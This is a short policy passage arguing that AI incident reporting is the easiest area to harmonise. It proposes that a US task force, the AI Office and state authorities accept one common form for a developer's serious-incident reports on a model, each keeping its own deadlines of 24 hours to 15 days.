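
Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. The developer could have from 24 hours to 15 days to report a serious incident involving model A, depending on the authority and the kind of incident. The authorities could keep their own deadlines and definitions but accept the same form, with the developer marking which details each authority may see. The US task force has not finished its reporting system, so it could still adopt a form that the AI Office and the states also accept.
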